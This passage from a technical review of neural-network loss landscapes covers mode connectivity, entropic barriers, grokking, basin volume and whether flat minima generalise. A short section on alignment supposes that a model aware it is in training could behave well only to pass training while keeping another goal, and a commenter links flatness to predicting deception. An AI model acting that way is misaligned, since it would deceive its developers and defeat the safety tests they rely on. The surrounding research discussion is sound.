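Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering of neurons can join by a straight line without a barrier. SGD did not produce these solutions, so they do not refute the conjecture that SGD solutions share a single basin after reordering. They do imply that any such basin depends on training and not on the architecture alone. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a reordering that aligns a network with one other network from a single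 reordering that aligns it with all the others at once. Most experiments support only the weaker, pairwise claim. Even if network A can be aligned with B and B with C, there may still be a barrier between A and C.

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because their attention layers also have continuous symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a wider set of symmetries to find the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026) extended this to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They applied transformations to both networks that don't change what either computes, and trained these transformations to lower the loss on the line between the networks.

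For two language models from the Pythia family with a billion weights each, the barrier on Wikipedia text was 4.60 without any alignment and 4.75 after bringing the weights as close together as possible. The trained transformations cut it to 0.23. A barrier of 4.60 divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 100, while one of 0.23 divides it by about 1.26. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo models of similar size, with 7 billion. Li and Shen suspect that differences in data, starting point or training are the cause.

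Many separate basins are thus near-copies of each other, which suggests that training finds fewer distinct functions than the raw barriers imply. But the copies are still in different places in weight space, and gradient descent does not relabel neurons, so a run that has settled in one copy stays there unless it can cross the barrier to another.

### Rising curvature along flat paths

In practice, training runs stay near one solution even when the loss is nearly flat along a path to another. Di Carlo and colleagues explain this by an entropic barrier, a rise in curvature along the path. Gradient noise pushes the weights towards lower curvature, and so back towards the solution they came from.

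In one experiment, researchers trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from several random starts and joined pairs of solutions with AutoNEB. The paths had no loss barrier, and the loss was often lower along them than at their ends. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace both rose sharply away from the ends. The researchers also estimated the upper part of the Hessian spectrum for one path, and all of it shifted upwards. The valley therefore narrows in many directions, which makes the barrier caused by curvature much stronger.

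Lower loss often goes with higher sharpness during training, so the rise in curvature could simply reflect the lower loss inside the path. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss fell only between the first and second pivots, then stayed about constant while the curvature kept rising.

To measure the push directly, they placed networks at points along one path and trained them with a modified SGD that repeatedly takes 15 ordinary steps and then moves the weights to the nearest point on the path. Returning to the path after every step would have removed the sideways swings that cause the push.

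The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from it took longer. On the last stretch they moved uphill, since the loss is slightly higher at the ends. Smaller batches and larger learning rates both sped up the return. The learning rate effect remained when time was counted as steps multiplied by learning rate, so longer steps alone do not explain it. Both effects are expected from an entropic force. Adam and SGD with momentum returned faster still, but momentum also lengthens the effective steps, which this measure of time leaves out.

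This is strong evidence that noise pushes the weights towards the ends of these paths, but weaker evidence that the push is what confines an ordinary run. When the networks weren't forced back to the path, they left it in other directions, so an ordinary run isn't limited to moving forwards or backwards along it.

Di Carlo and colleagues caution that a vast number of low-loss paths join any two solutions, and that the search method influences which one is found. AutoNEB lowers the loss without regard to curvature, so it could miss a flatter path. But they also saw similar humps in curvature along straight lines, where the choice of path has a different bias.

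Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 networks. They trained the networks with a shared data order for k epochs, gave each its own order from then on, and measured loss and sharpness along the straight lines between the trained networks. The hump in the loss shrank quickly as k increased. The hump in sharpness persisted to larger k, so for late splits the loss was almost flat along the line while the curvature still rose in the middle. A deeper network on CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern. The researchers conclude that loss barriers dominate the choice of region early in training and that entropic barriers matter relatively more later.

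The way the humps are compared complicates this conclusion. The size of each hump, in loss and in sharpness, is taken as the highest value on the line divided by the lowest. These ratios do not measure how strongly each hump pushes the weights, which also depends on the noise.

The average of two weight vectors of equal length is also shorter than either, unless they point the same way. If they are at right angles, it is shorter by a factor of √2. In layers with batch normalisation, which ResNets normally use, shrinking the weights by that factor doubles the curvature without changing the function. Some of the hump may therefore come from shorter weights. The higher curvature would still affect the optimiser, but the hump would be a less reliable measure of how different the networks in the middle are.

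Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that entropic barriers might keep training away from solutions that fit the data but generalise badly. They leave testing this idea to future work.

### One changed weight

In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, the two copies see different noise for the rest of the run. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked how small a difference is enough to send the copies to different basins. They gave both copies the same data order and the same image alterations, and removed hardware randomness. The only difference was a single change to one copy's weights at a chosen step.

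For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier between the finished networks. The network was already far less sensitive after 0.5% of training, when the learning rate was still warming up. From the halfway point on, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. The basin therefore becomes fixed gradually, as the disturbance needed to change it grows throughout training. The times Frankle and colleagues report are when that disturbance becomes larger than ordinary training noise.

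Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers. The two copies also represented the same images differently in their last layers, and the difference grew with the size of the barrier. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions. They acknowledge that a better search might find an ordering that lowers the barriers, but they consider this unlikely because the same method does lower the barriers between networks with unrelated starting points.

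At the start of training, the direction of the change hardly mattered. Later, changes along a batch gradient had a larger effect than changes of the same size in random directions. We would expect this if curvature amplifies the change, since batch gradients tend to point along directions of high curvature. A longer warmup, larger batches, and a wider and shallower network made runs less sensitive. Adam and weight decay made them more sensitive, which Kwok and colleagues tentatively attribute to sharpness.

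But curvature above the stability limit can't be the whole explanation. On a parabola, it would make the distance between the two copies grow exponentially, and the measured distance did not grow that way. Also, none of the combinations of settings tested removed the sensitivity at the start.

Networks that have already trained on one task are much harder to disturb while they learn another. Longer pre-training made this second stage more stable for image classifiers, but not always for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a model for analysing text, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one text answers or implies another, the version with the most pre-training gave the largest barriers. More pre-training also led to larger barriers when they fine-tuned OLMo on school mathematics problems.

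Some researchers speculate that very long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that small changes disrupt it. Whatever the cause, we can't assume that every further training step makes a run more likely to stay in its basin, at least once the task changes.

### Grokking as a test case

Alethea Power and colleagues trained transformers on modular arithmetic and found that training accuracy soon approached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. If the delay is the time noise takes to push the weights over a barrier, grokking would be a visible example of a barrier controlling what a network learns.

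In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied a three-layer linear network with 170 weights that had to learn two relationships, one slightly weaker than the other. The barriers in its loss landscape come from weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss.

A penalty on the weights can trap a network at zero even when a better solution exists. Suppose a network is a chain of three weights whose product should be 0.8, and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of their squares. Raising all three weights from 0 to 0.1 makes the product only 0.001. The error term falls by 0.0008 but the penalty rises by 0.0015, so the total loss goes up. Raising them from 0 to 0.5 makes the product 0.125 and lowers the total loss by about 0.055. With two weights instead of three, the trap disappears.

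Ersoy and Wiesner put their network into such traps on purpose. They raised the weight decay until the network lost one or both relationships, lowered it again, and waited:

| Starting point | Time to learn both relationships |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Trapped with one relationship | About 5,500 epochs |
| Trapped with none | Over 10,000 epochs |

They then varied the learning rate η over a tenfold range at a fixed batch size B, averaging 50 runs at each of five values. The logarithm of the waiting time grew in proportion to B/η (R² = 0.991). This matches the classical formula for noise-driven escape and is good evidence that noise carries this network out of the trap.

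The height of the barrier is much less certain. The slope of the fit implies an effective barrier of 0.15, give or take 0.05, while Ersoy and Wiesner put the barrier along the lowest path at 0.003. They attribute the fifty-fold gap to the curvature in the other 169 directions. But in the classical formula, curvature multiplies the wait by the same factor at every noise level. This shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope, so curvature cannot explain the gap.

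The lower figure, 0.003, is also doubtful, since the paper's own formula gives about 0.028 for the stated values. For those values, the formula also gives the solution with both relationships a loss about 0.02 higher than the trap's, so escaping the trap would lead to a worse solution. The formula evidently doesn't describe the trained network accurately, and the comparison between 0.15 and 0.003 is weak evidence.

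The resemblance to grokking is also partial. In a version with 25 training examples, test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply. But training error plateaued and dropped at the same time, because a linear network cannot memorise noisy examples. In the usual form of grokking, the network fits its training data long before test error drops. Runs from random starts did not fall into the trap.

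Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for the kind of network in which grokking was first seen. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, they trained one-layer transformers to find the remainder when sums such as x + y and x² + y are divided by 67. They estimated how much of weight space belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampler pushes the weights away from combinations it has already visited until it visits all of them equally often. They estimated each combination's volume from the push it needed.

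An entropic barrier would appear as a dip in volume between the memorising and the generalising networks, but Zhang and colleagues found no such dip, and no rise in training loss either. They compare the memorising network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves and then changes extremely slowly. On their account, nothing blocks the way to the generalising solution, but the network moves slowly because the gradients become tiny once the training loss is tiny. An optimiser they built from their sampler learned modular addition with almost no delay between training and test accuracy, which supports the idea that the delay depends on how the optimiser explores.

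Both results can be right, because the studies looked for different barriers in different networks. In the linear network, the barrier exists only when the loss includes the weight penalty. Zhang and colleagues mapped the training loss without a penalty, so their map would not show that kind of barrier. The map also reduces each network's hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers, training loss and test accuracy. Networks that match on both can lie in regions far apart, and the map would not show a barrier between those regions.

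Their own, simpler explanation for disagreeing with Noa Rubin and colleagues, who earlier found a barrier in two-layer networks, is that the architectures and data were different. Noise-driven escape can thus produce a long delay followed by sudden learning, but nobody has shown that it causes the delay in arithmetic transformers.

### Why alignment researchers ask about the path

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, ask the same question about behaviour instead of basins. In 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger wrote about path dependence, which is how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, every reasonable training run produces much the same model. Researchers could then predict its behaviour from general properties of the solutions that training favours, such as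 simplicity, and small interventions during training would have little effect.

If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things can affect the outcome. For example, a model that understands it is in training before it acquires the intended goal might behave well just to get through training, while keeping some other goal. Under high path dependence, developers could hope to steer the outcome by intervening early, but safety tests on one training run would be a poor guide to the next.

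Experiments on barriers compare weights and losses, so they give only indirect evidence about how networks behave. Networks may behave alike in every way that matters even if they are in different basins, and those in the same basin still disagree on individual examples. The most relevant evidence comes from fine-tuned language models. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found in 2023 that training noise alone can send these models to different basins, and that models in the same basin tend to generalise to unfamiliar examples in the same way.

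## Basin volume and the arguments that wide minima generalise

One popular explanation of why neural networks generalise is that training tends to land in basins that occupy a large volume of weight space, and that networks in such basins do better on new data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, call the first claim the volume hypothesis and the second the flat minima hypothesis. How well the volume hypothesis holds seems to depend on the amount of training data. The flat minima hypothesis fails as a general rule, because a network trained on more data can generalise better and still have a narrower basin.

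Basin volume is the size of the region around a solution in which the loss stays below a chosen threshold c. If all eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian H are positive, this region is roughly an ellipsoid that extends a distance √(2c/λᵢ) along each eigenvector. Its volume is therefore proportional to 1/√(det H), which also appears in the theory of noisy training. Small differences in width compound across dimensions, so making a basin 1% narrower in each of a million directions divides its volume by about 10⁴³⁶⁵.

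### Measuring a basin from random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, estimated volumes in three steps:

1. Draw a random direction and move along it from the solution until the loss reaches the threshold. Call the distance r.
2. Repeat this for many directions. They used 3,000.
3. Average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

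This estimate converges to the exact volume of the part of the basin that straight lines from the solution can reach as the number of directions grows, but it can be badly wrong with a few thousand directions because each radius is raised to the power n. In a network with 10,000 weights, a direction with radius 1.01 counts 10⁴³ times as much as one with radius 1, so the largest radius in the sample practically determines the estimate.

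The sample is also likely to miss the longest directions. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and because of the short ones it reaches the surface at a radius of about 1.4. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude.

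In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) reduce this error by rescaling the random directions so that they point more towards the flat ones, then correcting the average for the rescaling. In the example, the ideal rescaling multiplies components along the short axes by 0.1 and those along the long axes by 10. In the new coordinates the ellipsoid is a ball, so a single direction gives the exact volume. For large networks, they calculate the rescaling from the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps.

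The method rarely overestimates basin volume by much. The chance that an estimate is 10ᵐ times the true volume or more is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so the larger of two estimates is nearly always the better one. Nobody knows how far below the true volume the best estimates still are.

Scherlis and Belrose compute the probability that a random initialisation falls in the region, instead of the region's ordinary volume. Weights that have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, make the ordinary volume infinite. They also define the region by how little the network's predictions change, rather than by its loss. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the probability at 1 in 10^360,000,000.

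Volume is less sensitive to rescaling than sharpness is. Multiplying p weights by α and dividing q others by α multiplies the volume by α^(p−q), which is 1 when p = q. In the two-weight model, the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore have equal volumes, although the first has sharpness 2 and the second has sharpness 100.

### Poisoned networks

Solutions that fit the training data but generalise poorly are easy to find by deliberate search. Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify the training examples correctly and a second, "poison" set wrongly. On a toy problem with two classes, they started this poisoned training from points along an ordinary run. Each time they found a nearby solution that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run reached 98.5%, so distance does not explain why it avoided the bad solutions.

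They then compared volumes on photographs of house numbers. The ordinary network classified 97.1% of new images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%, although both fitted the training images perfectly. The basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, an average difference of 9% in width produces that ratio.

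Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with a network of 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network again ended with the smaller volume, even when they measured volume using only clean training images, which both networks classified equally well. But for much of training it had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around step 30,000, when its performance on new images also began to get worse.

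These results are consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they are a weak test of it. A poisoned network must fit extra examples that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so it should tolerate less change in its weights. It is harder to show that volume determines the choice between solutions that ordinary training might reach.

For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two factors:

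P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Here a region's volume is its probability under random initialisation, and its density is how strongly training concentrates runs there relative to its volume. If training sampled solutions purely by volume, the density ratio between any two regions would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose consider this unlikely because gradient descent contracts steep directions faster than flat ones and gradient noise is uneven. Their weaker version of the hypothesis requires only that the volume ratio matter more than the density ratio.

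### Guessing the weights

A direct test of the volume argument is to find solutions without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew a network's weights at random and repeated this until the network classified every training example correctly. This method finds solutions exactly in proportion to their volume, but it is extremely slow. If random networks labelled images like coin flips, fitting 32 images from two classes would take about 4 billion guesses. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, with a network of over 10,000 weights, and reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

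Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss, after normalising the weights, according to their slides about the work. Without this matching, SGD would do much better, because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem in the experiments by Chiang and colleagues, which started SGD from weights far larger than usual, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights produce very large class scores, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and learning almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this start classified 83.6% of new images correctly, compared with 82.8% for guessing. From a standard start, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve with the standard start, because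 multiplying a whole layer of this network by a positive number does not change which class it chooses.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, and it improved nearly all of them. Increasing width helped SGD but not guessing, while increasing depth usually hurt guessing and often SGD. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guessing generalises worse as the model widens in matrix factorisation, which supports their conclusion about width.

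With so few images, then, the solutions that SGD finds are better than the typical solution. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, asked whether this changes with more data. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of networks. Guessing was no longer feasible, so they used a sampler like the one in the grokking study by Zhang and colleagues to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The most common test accuracy among networks that fit the data is what guessing would give. These are their results for handwritten digits in ten classes:

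| Training images | Typical fit, 76,000 weights | SGD | Typical fit, 152,000 weights | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 30.9% | 58.0% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 83.6% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 87.3% |

Pakman and colleagues made 12 comparisons, covering three architectures, two datasets, and training with full and small batches. The gap shrank in all 12 as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300, but it grew in 4 of them as the number rose from 300 to 600. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate.

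The trend is less clear if we compare errors instead of accuracies. With 30 images, the typical fit makes about 1.6 times as many errors as SGD in both networks. With 600, the ratio falls to 1.4 in the smaller network but rises to 1.8 in the larger one. The gap in accuracy therefore shrinks partly because all the networks are improving.

*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) gives stronger support for the volume hypothesis. It estimated volumes for several learning tasks and found that the most common solutions generally did better than those reached by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width favours SGD.

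### Fewer bits for coarser weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum with a large basin should generalise well because its weights need not be exact, which gives it a short description. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. If each must be accurate to within 0.001, there are 1,000 distinguishable values, and recording one takes about 10 bits. If an error of 0.004 is acceptable, there are 250 values, and 8 bits are enough. A network with 1,000 weights then needs 8,000 bits instead of 10,000.

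The acceptable error in each weight is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the curvature, so dividing the curvature by four saves one bit per weight. Over the whole network, the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin volumes.

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. A network that is wrong on 10% of new examples has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, of classifying 1,000 random training examples correctly by luck. There are about 10³⁰ descriptions of 100 bits, so the chance that any such network classifies all 1,000 correctly is at most about 10⁻¹⁶. With 200 bits there are about 10⁶⁰ descriptions, and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

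Real networks are far from this regime. The estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits of a single-precision number. The true volume may be much larger than estimated, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very improbable at initialisation. Either way, the figure is more useful for comparing networks than for guaranteeing their performance.

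Huang and colleagues also give a geometric reason why wide minima generalise. Changing a classifier's weights shifts the boundary between its classes. If the weights can change a lot without causing errors, no training example can be close to the boundary, so similar new examples should fall on the correct side too. They tested this with rings of red and blue points. When the rings were far apart, the network learned the circular boundary between them. When the rings were close together, a circle had to pass near many points, and the preference for wide basins led the network to learn an irregular boundary instead of the simple circular one.

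### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory turns the advantage of coarse weights into a guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let Q be a distribution of noisy copies of the trained network, and P a distribution over weights that we choose before seeing the data. One standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

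R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

R̂(Q) is the average error rate of the noisy copies on the training data, and R(Q) is their average error rate on new data. KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P.

Suppose Q adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights, and P adds the same noise to the initial weights. If training moved the weights a distance D, the KL term is D²/(2σ²). For D = 20, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

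| Noise σ | KL | Largest possible gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80,000 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 1,250 | 0.11 |

More noise makes the second term smaller but usually raises the training error R̂(Q). In a flat minimum the training error rises slowly, so we can use a larger σ and get a better guarantee. (Choosing σ after seeing the data adds a small extra term.)

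The bound is loose for several reasons. P cannot depend on the training data, so every useful movement of the weights loosens the bound. Noise of equal size in all directions has to be small enough for the steepest directions, even if it could be far larger in most others. The bound also has to hold for any source of data, and it applies to the noisy copies rather than the trained network. Huang and colleagues note that such bounds are often worse than those from counting parameters, although Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained meaningful bounds for flat minima in 2017.

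A loose bound tells us little about a sharp minimum. It fails to guarantee good performance there, but it doesn't predict bad performance.

### When the flattest fits must generalise

Vardhan and colleagues proved that nearly flattest fits generalise under certain conditions in a multi-index model, where the labels depend on only a few input directions. They also proved a result about fits that generalise badly in this setting. If a network fits the data exactly but its hidden neurons point away from those directions, its Hessian trace is far above the minimum. For ReLU networks, the trace is at least about √m times the minimum, where m is the number of examples, and no rescaling can remove the difference.

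A rough calculation shows where √m comes from. Let aⱼ be the output weight of neuron j when its input weights have length 1. After the best rescaling, the trace is about √d · Σ|aⱼ|, where d is the number of inputs. A network that has learned the true directions needs only a few neurons, so Σ|aⱼ| does not grow with m. A network could also memorise the data by pointing one neuron at each example. An example has length about √d, so each neuron needs an output weight of about 1/√d. With m = d, as in the theorem, the sum is about √m, so with 10,000 examples the memorising network is about a hundred times sharper.

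The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs. Vardhan and colleagues point to earlier counterexamples with inputs of only +1 and −1, in which some of the flattest fits generalise badly. The theorem also does not establish which of two moderately flat solutions generalises better.

### Better solutions can be sharper

More training data usually gives a better network. To find out how it affects the basin, Fan and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data and measured all their basins on the same small training set. A network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, so it and a network trained on only those 60 are both solutions for the small set. They used 500 random directions per network, scaled to the size of the weights, and usually a loss threshold of 0.1.

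In the small set's loss landscape, the networks trained on little data had much larger basins than those trained on more data, and they generalised far worse. For the digits, the 60-example network was further from the loss threshold at every threshold tested, whether the comparison used the largest, average or smallest distance. With one simple architecture, test accuracy was 97.7% after training on all the digits and 67.5% after training on 0.1% of them. These results contradict the idea that the flatter of two solutions generalises better, but they fit the volume hypothesis, since training on the small set finds the large basins and misses the better, narrower ones.

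More data changes which solutions are available. As Fan and colleagues added examples, nearly all basins shrank, but those of networks that had not trained on the new examples shrank fastest and often vanished. On four image datasets, for a training set of a given size, the networks trained on that set had the largest basins. The basin radius followed a power law in the number of examples, D. For the simple digit network, it was proportional to D^(−0.18), so ten times as much data made the basin about a third narrower. The exponent differed between architectures and tended to be closer to zero for those that did well with little data.

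Most sharp solutions generalise poorly, so searching for them would not help. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples instead of correct ones, the basins shrank even more, and adding only about 3% was often enough for a visible effect. Among solutions for the same data, flatter ones tended to generalise better. Smaller batches gave larger basins and higher test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. The sign of the relationship between basin volume and test accuracy therefore depends on whether we vary the optimiser or the data.

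On the toy problem with two classes and on modular arithmetic, networks trained on less data sometimes ended up in smaller basins than networks trained on more data, though the differences were no larger than those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together occupy more space than a few large ones. This is possible, but it makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute, because nobody has counted the basins.

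Fan and colleagues' grokking experiment is another counterexample to the flat minima hypothesis. They trained small networks on a third of all sums modulo 97 and extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs. The training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose abruptly after a long delay, and basin volume fell steadily throughout. The networks therefore had smaller basins once they had learned the rule than when they had only memorised the examples. Fan and colleagues note that the final network can still be simple. Other researchers have found that it implements a compact algorithm and compresses well, so a network can have a short description even if its weights must be specified precisely.

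Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that generalising solutions have the larger volume in grokking. But their estimate covers all generalising networks together, while Fan and colleagues measured the basin around one network at a time. The results can both be right if each generalising solution has a small basin but there are very many of them. The two studies also used different architectures, which might explain the difference instead.

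### Networks that discard information

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, tries to predict which networks have flat basins from how they process their inputs. The set of solutions usually has dimension n − m, for n weights and m examples with one output each, but the dimension can be higher if some of the examples impose redundant constraints.

The gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, one for each of the m examples, determine whether any constraints are redundant. If these gradients are linearly independent, every example removes one dimension. If only r of them are independent, the Hessian at an exact fit has rank r under squared error, which leaves n − r directions with no curvature.

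Hebbar argues that gradients become dependent when a network discards information. Suppose an early layer gives the same output for five different inputs. The later layers then compute the same thing for all five, so the five gradients are identical for the later weights and can differ only for the earlier ones. If the outputs match because all the layer's ReLU neurons are off, the gradients for the earlier weights are zero, which makes all five gradients identical. The five examples then impose one constraint instead of five, so the network gains four flat directions.

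The evidence that training tends to find such networks is weak. In Hebbar's own experiments, with about 20 weights and four examples, the dimension of a solution set poorly predicted which solution training found. In further tests on very small datasets, adding weights made solutions with extra flat directions less likely, possibly because other solutions became more numerous.

Among other objections, the commenter carboniferous_umbraculum pointed out that the mathematics is standard and that "information loss" may be little more than another name for dependent gradients. It is also unclear whether dependent gradients always come from discarded information. Lucius Bushnaq argued that the steepness of the remaining directions matters too. Removing a constraint that would have confined a weight to a hundredth of its usual range multiplies the volume by 100, while removing one that would have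 confined it to half that range only doubles the volume.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, explained that alignment researchers care because, if training does favour flat basins, knowing what makes a basin flat could help predict how a trained model will behave, including whether it will be deceptive. Shah found the evidence that training favours flat basins inconclusive.

### Volume where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues

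Counting flat directions treats every zero eigenvalue alike, but the loss may still rise along such a direction, only more slowly than a parabola. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with these cases. Its main tool for neural networks is the local learning coefficient, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced. It measures how fast the volume V(c) of the region within c of the minimum loss shrinks as c goes to zero:

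V(c) ∝ c^q

The exponent q is the coefficient. These are its values for three losses with two weights, where x and y are confined to a finite range:

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Volume | Coefficient q |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | ∝ c | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | ∝ c^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| x² | 2, 0 | ∝ c^(1/2) | 1/2 |

The last two losses have the same Hessian but different coefficients. The coefficient q is n/2 when all n eigenvalues are positive, and any kind of flatness lowers it from there. A lower q also means a shorter description, because each halving of the permitted rise in loss adds q bits.

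Rescaling the weights multiplies V(c) by a constant and leaves the coefficient q unchanged, so q avoids the rescaling objection. For the same reason, q does not reflect ordinary differences in curvature. The losses x² and 100x² both have q = 1/2, although the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent is a hundred times smaller on the second. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, therefore argues that generalisation depends on more than broad basins.

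Measuring q is difficult because it describes the limit of very small c. Published estimates for real networks are well below n/2. But Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around Pythia 31M shrank at the rate of a purely quadratic basin, with exponent n/2. They suspect that using predictions instead of loss, or the Gaussian weighting, hides the flatter directions. Their sampling method may also contribute, because nearly every random direction has some component along a steep axis. The basin's radius along such a direction shrinks like √c, so the estimated exponent is n/2 even if many directions are flat.

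## What experiments show about curvature and generalisation

Flatter solutions tend to generalise better among small convolutional image classifiers trained from scratch. Among large pre-trained transformers, the link is weak or missing, and it sometimes reverses on data unlike the training data. In most of the experiments, the learning rate affects both sharpness and test performance, so the two can be correlated even if neither influences the other.

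### Batch size: the experiments of 2016 and 2017

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data. They trained each network from five random starting points with each batch size, continuing until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and expressed the increase as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss.

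| Network and data | Test accuracy, small → large batches | Sharpness, small → large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% → 97.8% | 1.2 → 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% → 59.5% | 1.4 → 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% → 77.3% | 28.6 → 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% → 87.3% | 8.7 → 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% → 46.5% | 29.9 → 259 |
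| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% → 57.8% | 12.8 → 422 |

Large batches gave sharper and less accurate solutions than small batches every time, but the difference in sharpness was a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On handwritten digits, the large-batch solution was 167 times sharper but only 0.2 percentage points less accurate, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network it was 9 times sharper and 3 points less accurate. Keskar and colleagues also tried data augmentation and two other remedies on the large-batch runs, which narrowed the accuracy gap but left the solutions relatively sharp.

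Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, traced the accuracy gap between small-batch and large-batch training to the number of updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs give about 39,000 updates with batches of 128 but about 1,200 with batches of 4,096. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. By that rule, the large-batch run would end about two-thirds as far from its starting point as the small-batch run.

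They made three changes to large-batch training:

1. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which keeps the noise in each update the same.
2. They computed the batch normalisation statistics over small groups of examples instead of the whole batch.
3. They trained for more epochs, so that the number of updates matched the small-batch run.

The first two changes cut the gap from about 5 percentage points to 1 or 2, and adding the third closed it.

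More updates might still have helped in Keskar's runs, even though these had continued until the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues found that a network kept benefiting from training at the high initial learning rate while its training and validation errors stayed flat, though the benefit appeared only after the learning rate fell. A loss landscape shaped like a river valley would produce this pattern, because bouncing between the valley's walls would hide progress along its floor.

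Large batches therefore need not generalise worse. This does not settle whether flatness matters. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that it does when they suggested that wide minima lie further from the initial weights and take more updates to reach.

### Rankings of thousands of networks

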